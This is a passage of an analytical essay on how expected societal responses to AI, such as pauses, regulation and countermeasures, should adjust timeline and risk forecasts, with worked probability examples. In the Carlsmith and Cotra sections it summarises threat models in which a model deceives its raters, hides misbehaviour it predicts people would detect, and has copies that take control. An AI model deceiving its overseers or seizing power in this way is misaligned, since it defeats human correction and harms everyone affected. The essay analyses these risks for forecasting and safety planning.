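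None of these methods, as the post describes them, models legislatures, strikes or treaties. Instead, the group makes its forecast conditional, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a sound way to forecast a technology, but readers can easily miss the condition because it isn't in the post's title, which says the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "After All". The group also calls these its all-things-considered forecasts, which seems to mean that the forecasters weighed all their models together, not that they accounted for what people might do to stop AI.

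Someone who wants to bet on the date has to supply the missing part. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown in time to matter is 20% likely. The overall probability is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

The condition allows for some precautions by companies. The data come from companies that had already delayed releases and paused some training, so extending the trend into 2027 also extends their 2026 level of caution. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced 20 days after the forecast, has too small an effect to violate the condition.

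The post is also a warning. It argues that companies are not on track to align such a system, and calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That pause would leave the forecast's condition unmet, but a few pauses of several weeks would not. If those are the only delays and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast will have been wrong.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50%. He wrote that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments acted together to limit AI's progress. He advised readers to prepare both for superintelligence in 2027 and for its failure to arrive. A plan that depends on society slowing AI down also needs an alternative in case that doesn't happen.

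### Giving regulation its own probability

In their 2023 paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders included society's response when they calculated the probability that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost by 2043. They listed ten events that would all have to happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

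| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
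| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the table gives about 0.4%. Regulation has a 30% chance of derailing AGI if everything above it in the table has gone well, but it contributes little to the low total. Removing the regulation step would raise the result to about 0.57%. Removing all of the last five steps would raise it to only about 1.1%, so nearly all of the pessimism about AGI comes from the technology and its costs.

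Critics object that multiplying many probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the fourth should be higher.

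Small errors also compound. If ten steps each have a 90% chance, all ten happen about 35% of the time, but a forecaster who puts each at 80% will get about 11%. The method can be valid if the forecaster really imagines the earlier steps succeeding when estimating each one, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant to, but this is hard to do. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk from AI also multiplies a series of steps and is open to the same objection.

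The probability for the regulation step is hard to estimate because it assumes a world that already has cheap AGI, capable robots and a huge supply of chips. Governments that allowed all this may be unlikely to stop AI, or they may be much more frightened than they are today and so more likely to stop it. The 70% estimate could therefore be too high or too low. The same political decisions could also affect the chip and power step.

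Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's total of below 1% now looks much too low beside the AI Futures Project's November forecast for white-collar work. The two forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also required cheap robots, but if the November forecast is even roughly right, a chance below 1% fifteen years later would be strange. The paper's treatment of regulation is still useful, because a reader who disagrees with the 70% can change it and see how the total changes.

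### Fixing AI's progress and asking about the economy

A forecaster can also hold AI's progress fixed and ask how society will respond to it. The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues did this in a survey published in March 2026. They asked economists, AI specialists and others what would happen to the American economy under scenarios in which AI progressed at different speeds.

This design lets economists answer without first settling how fast AI will improve. However, a forecast for the rapid scenario assumes that no law or pause has prevented rapid progress. If mass layoffs led voters to demand restrictions, the scenario might end before its later economic effects appeared.

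The survey also covered which policies experts support, such as retraining workers, but supporting a policy is different from predicting that Congress will fund it. A forecast would require asking the same experts how likely each policy is to become law by a certain date.

### Institutions that adapt throughout

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat society's response as a constant influence on AI rather than a late reaction to a crisis. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products, and adopting those products across the economy. Adoption is slow because companies have to reorganise work, customers have to trust the results, and regulators and courts hold people responsible for failures. Similarly, factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings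 around it.

A hospital, for example, would test a new model, negotiate with insurers and keep doctors in charge of most decisions, rather than hand over patient care on the day the model was released. On this view, a forecast that infers an AI's effects on the world directly from its test scores leaves out most of what determines those effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat AI. A reader can accept the description without the prediction. The prediction also depends partly on the recommendation, since AI is more likely to remain under control if institutions follow it.

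The main difficulty for this view is that AI companies can use their own models for AI research without needing customers, insurers or licences, so the constraints that slow adoption in a hospital barely apply. *AI 2027* places the dangerous part of the takeoff inside these companies. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research has its own bottlenecks, such as the computing power needed for experiments, but a shortage of computing power is not a social response.

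They clarified the limits of their view in November 2025, in a joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors. Both sides thought AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for it. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether strong AGI is close, and events since then have fit *AI 2027* better.

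### Questions to ask of a forecast

Suppose a headline announces a 50% chance that AI will do all office work by 2030. Four questions would help a reader decide what the number means:

1. **What can react?** The forecast may let companies adopt AI but leave out voters, courts and the companies' own decisions to pause. An extended trend usually assumes that people will be about as cautious as they were when someone collected the data.
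2. **How fast can it react?** The forecast should leave enough lead time for the response it expects, counted from when outsiders learn of the danger.
3. **In which direction does the reaction push?** Governments may restrict AI, subsidise it, or do both at once. A forecast that includes only restrictions will tend to give dates that are too late.
4. **Is the headline number conditional?** If the 50% assumes that nobody slows AI down, the reader still has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much it would change the date. If the forecaster has already counted likely slowdowns, the number needs no further adjustment for them.

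## How much an expected response should change an estimate of AI risk

Suppose a forecaster assumes that society won't change in response to AI progress and estimates a 20% risk of an AI catastrophe. How much the forecaster should adjust this estimate for society's response depends on how likely a major response is and how it would affect the risk.

In this illustrative example, the risk is 20% with no new response, and there is an 80% chance of a major response, such as binding limits on training. A major response has a 60% chance of halving the risk and a 30% chance of leaving it unchanged because it comes too late or addresses the wrong problem. It has a 10% chance of raising the risk by half, for instance by setting off a race.

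| Effect of the response | Share of responses | Risk afterwards | Share × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Comes too late or misses the point | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Raises the risk by half | 10% | 30% | 3% |

The last column adds up to 15%, which is the risk given a major response. There is also a 20% chance of no response, so the overall risk is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 15% = 16%.

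A response is very likely in this example, yet it lowers the estimate by only four percentage points. Now suppose that 90% of responses cut the risk by nine tenths, to 2%, and the rest do nothing. The risk given a response is then 3.8%, and the overall risk is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 3.8% ≈ 7%.

The next table varies the chance of a response, using the same two sets of assumptions about quality.

| Chance of a major response | Overall risk if responses are of mixed quality | Overall risk if 90% are excellent |
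|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5% | 11.9% |
| 80% | 16% | 7% |
| 100% | 15% | 3.8% |

If responses are of mixed quality, raising the chance of a response from 80% to 100% lowers the risk from 16% to 15%. Leaving the chance at 80% but making most responses excellent lowers the risk from 16% to 7%. Timing and quality therefore matter more here than whether a response occurs, partly because a response is already likely. If a response were unlikely, bringing one about would matter more, provided it was a good one.

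News about AI policy should affect an estimate in the same way. A forecaster who learns that a major response has begun, but nothing about its quality, should move only from 16% to 15%. Learning that the response is one of those that halve the risk would justify moving to 10%. Forecasters learned little about quality from the White House Accord of September 2026, because its effect depends on auditors whom the companies choose.

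The example also assumes that a response works equally well against every kind of danger. Suppose instead that half of the 20% risk comes from failures that develop visibly over years and half from failures that are sudden or hidden. A response that removes nine tenths of the visible risk and none of the rest leaves 1% + 10% = 11%, and even removing all of the visible risk would leave 10%.

### Estimates that already include a response

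These corrections apply only to an estimate that leaves out society's response. Many published estimates already include it, so lowering one of them to account for the response would count it twice.

The best-known detailed estimate is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He listed six things that would all have to be true by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

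| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Companies can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that would not seek power in unintended ways than one that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
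| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps to get a risk estimate of about 5%. Society's response affects three of the steps. In the third, he expected public backlash, regulation and legal liability to make companies less willing to use systems they were unsure of. In the fourth, he allowed for people seeing warning shots and reacting well enough to prevent very costly failures. In the fifth, he allowed for the world getting organised after a trillion dollars of damage.

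Carlsmith gave these reactions only limited weight, partly because people can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise an AI for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice, so warning shots could become rarer as the danger grew. But he pointed out that accidents had reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that people had largely refrained from cloning humans. He thought frightening AI failures might lead to worldwide bans that would otherwise seem out of the question.

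Cutting Carlsmith's 5% by a fifth, as in the 20%-to-16% example, would give 4% but would count these reactions twice. Changing the probabilities of the individual steps is better. Someone who thought people would correct almost nothing might raise the fourth step to 90% and the fifth to 70%, which gives about 12%. Someone made more hopeful by the events of 2026 might lower the same two steps to 50% and 30%, which gives about 3%.

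Carlsmith also gave a version with only three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Most of society's response is then included in the final 20%, where a reader can easily miss it.

By May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to above 10%. When he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, he still thought the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future.

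The philosopher Toby Ord was more explicit that his estimates included a response. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he estimated a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years, and a 1 in 6 chance from all causes. Both figures assumed that people would make substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grew. Without those efforts, he thought the total risk would be about twice as high.

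If the same factor applies to AI alone, Ord's estimate without a response would be about 1 in 5, the 20% in the example above. He would then be expecting more from society than the example with responses of mixed quality does. With an 80% chance of a response, halving the overall risk requires responses to cut it by 62.5% on average:

1 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

Four years later, in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of his rounded figures had moved far. He thought that governments' new interest in AI was good, that the race between large technology companies was bad, and that the overall direction was unclear. The pandemic had made him less confident that a visible threat would unite people. Unity had lasted only a few months, and spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

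In a more recent interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded in July, Ord says an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence is more plausible than people assume. If AI improves gradually, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems and will want to protect their own families and countries. But if AI speeds up its own development enough to fit five years of progress into one, the smaller failures that would otherwise prompt regulation might not happen.

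Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, is different because its argument is deliberately conditional. Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, imagined a company that trains a powerful model by having people rate its work on many kinds of tasks. The raters make mistakes, so the model sometimes scores better by deceiving them than by being honest. It learns to do whatever earns a high rating, and behaves well as long as people can correct it. Once many copies of the model are doing research that people can no longer follow, the copies may gain more by taking control than by pleasing the raters.

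Cotra assumed that companies would race ahead and make only basic safety efforts. She did not conclude that a takeover was inevitable, and thought countermeasures might prevent one. A reader who wants an overall estimate therefore has to add the chance that people use them. With invented numbers, suppose the risk is 70% without countermeasures and 10% with good ones, and good ones are 60% likely. The overall risk is

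0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%.

Since 2022 companies have added precautions such as monitoring their models during training, so anyone applying Cotra's argument now has to decide which countermeasures still count as new. She has since paid particular attention to the use of powerful AI to do much of the safety research, a countermeasure that companies rely on heavily.

A personal estimate from 2026 shows how much the method of combining forecasts can matter. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* breaks the risk into steps, including whether people would identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over. The author puts the chance that they would at 30%, and has become more hopeful about this step over the past year because companies and officials reacted to AI accidents. Even so, the author's overall estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, mainly because the author changed how much weight to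 give other people's views.

The author combined a personal figure of 42.22% with a median of 0.88% from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Their figure is the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The author gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% ≈ 17.42%.

Superforecasters normally try to predict what will actually happen, so their figure presumably already includes society's response. The author's greater confidence in that response changed the estimate much less than the choice of weights did. If the author had kept the 80% weight given to superforecasters a year earlier, the estimate would have been about 9%.

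### Whether a richer society buys more safety

A response may also have to last. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith's steps describe how the world might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought this could bias readers towards low estimates of the risk.

Suppose the risk is 1% every year and a response permanently halves it. Over 50 years, the total risk falls from about 39% to 22%. Over 500 years, it falls only from 99% to 92%. To have a good chance of surviving indefinitely, people must keep reducing the annual risk.

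Economists have asked whether people would keep doing this as they became richer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume, and the planner lets them consume a fraction x of it. The rest is what they give up for precautions, such as banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection.

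The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time. In their main example it is

δ = k × A^α × x^β,

where k, α and β are positive constants, and β is greater than both α and 1. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same, but a lower x makes it safer.

Take α = 1 and β = 2, and suppose technology becomes 16 times as productive. If people consume everything they can, the hazard rate is 16 times as high. But if they consume only an eighth of what they could, they still have twice as much as before, and the hazard rate falls to a quarter of its old level:

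16 × (1/8)² = 1/4.

A richer society would want to make this trade because extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, and staying alive matters more to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety "a luxury". For example, suppose a person's welfare is the logarithm of their consumption, measured in multiples of subsistence, and death counts as zero. Someone living at 10 times subsistence would give up about 2.3% of their consumption to avoid a 1% risk of death, and someone at 100 times subsistence would give up about 4.5%.

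The planner therefore accepts risky technologies while society is poor and spends more on safety as it grows richer. The hazard rate can rise and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar pattern for inequality. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the hazard rate falls fast enough to give civilisation some chance of surviving indefinitely.

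Faster growth can make long-term survival more likely. It may make each year more dangerous at first, but society spends fewer years in the dangerous period before it is rich enough to pay for safety. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the risk-minimising growth rate is usually positive and may be high.

Faster progress may not reduce risk if the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than living with it. A commenter in the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball means disaster. Drawing faster only brings the same black ball sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress would not change the total risk if each experiment is equally dangerous at any speed and there is no policy response.

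*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from such models. It discusses an early version of Aschenbrenner's model alongside one by the economist Charles Jones, in which safety research competes with other research for inventors, and concludes that, other things equal, safety may deserve more weight than faster growth.

The model gives some reason to expect people to spend more on AI safety as they become richer, but it is a weak basis for lowering an estimate of AI risk over the next few years. At 2% growth a year, incomes take about 35 years to double, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027. AI might speed up growth, but the danger could arrive just as quickly. The model also assumes that a single planner can impose precautions on everyone, whereas real decisions are split among competing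 companies and governments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make an exception for extreme policy failures.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the early versions of the model describe an economy that people still control. The planner might instead be an AI. If its values become fixed before anyone understands how growth adds to the risk, the AI may underestimate that risk and take too few precautions.

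Current spending also suggests that nobody is yet acting as the planner would. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones calculates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. A 1% risk spread over the next 20 years could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. No government spends close to that on AI safety. Governments may think the risk is far below 1%, but they may also be neglecting a risk that they would take seriously if they applied their own methods.

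### Optimism can defeat itself too

If people expect others to deal with AI risk, fewer of them may do anything about it. Schubert warned in his 2016 essay on sleepwalk bias that hopeful predictions, like gloomy ones, can be self-defeating. Because the stakes were enormous and few people were working on existential risk, he thought it would be dangerous if his argument led them to do less.

Game theorists study a simple version of this problem called the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts pays a cost. Suppose the cost is a tenth of the benefit to each person, and nobody can see what the others are doing. In the solution where everyone follows the same strategy, each person acts just often enough that the others are indifferent between acting and waiting. For a group of n people, this gives

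chance that nobody acts = 0.1^(n/(n − 1)).

With two people, each acts 90% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that nobody acts. With ten people, each acts only about 23% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to nearly 8%, even though more people could help.

AI risk is not a pure volunteer's dilemma, because one person's work is rarely enough and many people's contributions add up. People can also see much of what others are doing, and the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" may have encouraged more employees to sign. But if an official assumes that the companies are handling the problem while the companies wait for the official to regulate them, the official is in much the same position as the ten people.

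This objection is about how people might use an optimistic forecast, and it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. A forecaster who exaggerates the risk to keep people working may lose their trust when they find out. Exaggeration can also discourage them, since someone who thinks disaster is certain has little reason to try to prevent it.

It is more honest to publish the 20% and the 16% together and explain that the difference depends on people doing the work. Readers can then see that the lower figure is not a reason to stop. Even the 7% in the optimistic example would be a very high risk. Ord points out that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, so 7% would amount to about 560 million.

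### Where to direct effort

Barnett argued that society will not ignore AI risk. He therefore thought people worried about AI should focus on the problems that others would not solve without their help. Since he expected substantial regulation anyway, he preferred careful work on the content of the rules to broad public campaigns for regulation.

The first numerical example gives his view some support. The table shows how three changes would affect the overall risk of 16%.

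| Change | New overall risk |
|---|---|
| The chance of a major response rises from 80% to 90% | 15.5% |
| One response in ten halves the risk instead of coming too late or missing the point | 15.2% |
| The one response in ten that would have raised the risk halves it instead | 14.4% |

Replacing harmful responses with good ones lowers the risk estimate about three times as much as making a response more likely. But the table leaves out how hard each change is to achieve. A campaign might find it easier to persuade a legislature to act than to act well. Public pressure can also improve a law, for example by stopping companies from weakening an audit requirement.

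Barnett suggested that society might solve AI deception by default. He was more worried about value drift, in which the values of future AI systems change over a long period until they no longer match what people want. He thought hardly anyone was seriously addressing this, perhaps because people did not expect even the easier problems to be solved without heroic effort.

The main reply is that the expected response includes some of the effort he proposed to move to other problems. Some of his commenters credited years of funding and research with preparing the ground for the political activity of 2023. Suppose the chance of a major response is 80% with the people now working on AI risk and would be 60% without them. If they all left for other problems, the overall risk would rise from 16% to 17% if responses were of mixed quality, or from 7% to about 10% if most were excellent. The increase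 would be larger if the remaining responses were also worse without their advice.

"By default" can therefore mean that society will solve a problem if the people already working on it continue, in which case new recruits might do more good elsewhere. It can also mean that society will solve the problem even if those people leave, but that claim needs much stronger evidence. For deception, that evidence is still missing, since no American rule yet requires the tests Barnett had in mind.

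People also have to decide how soon their work should produce results. Ord recommends spreading effort across different timelines, with some people preparing for AGI next year and others building institutions that may take a decade. He thinks a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value because powerful AI could arrive first, but it would still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quicker one.

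Some of the slower work could be useful even if society reacts late. Ord says the United States and the Soviet Union once proved that they were destroying bombers by sawing them in half where the other side's spy planes could see. He thinks people found that solution only after working on the problem for a long time, whereas many people who have thought about verifying an AI agreement for less than a day say it is probably impossible. If a crisis suddenly makes governments willing to limit AI, they will have little time to invent a way to check that others comply. If researchers have already designed and tested one, a response that would otherwise have come too late could succeed.
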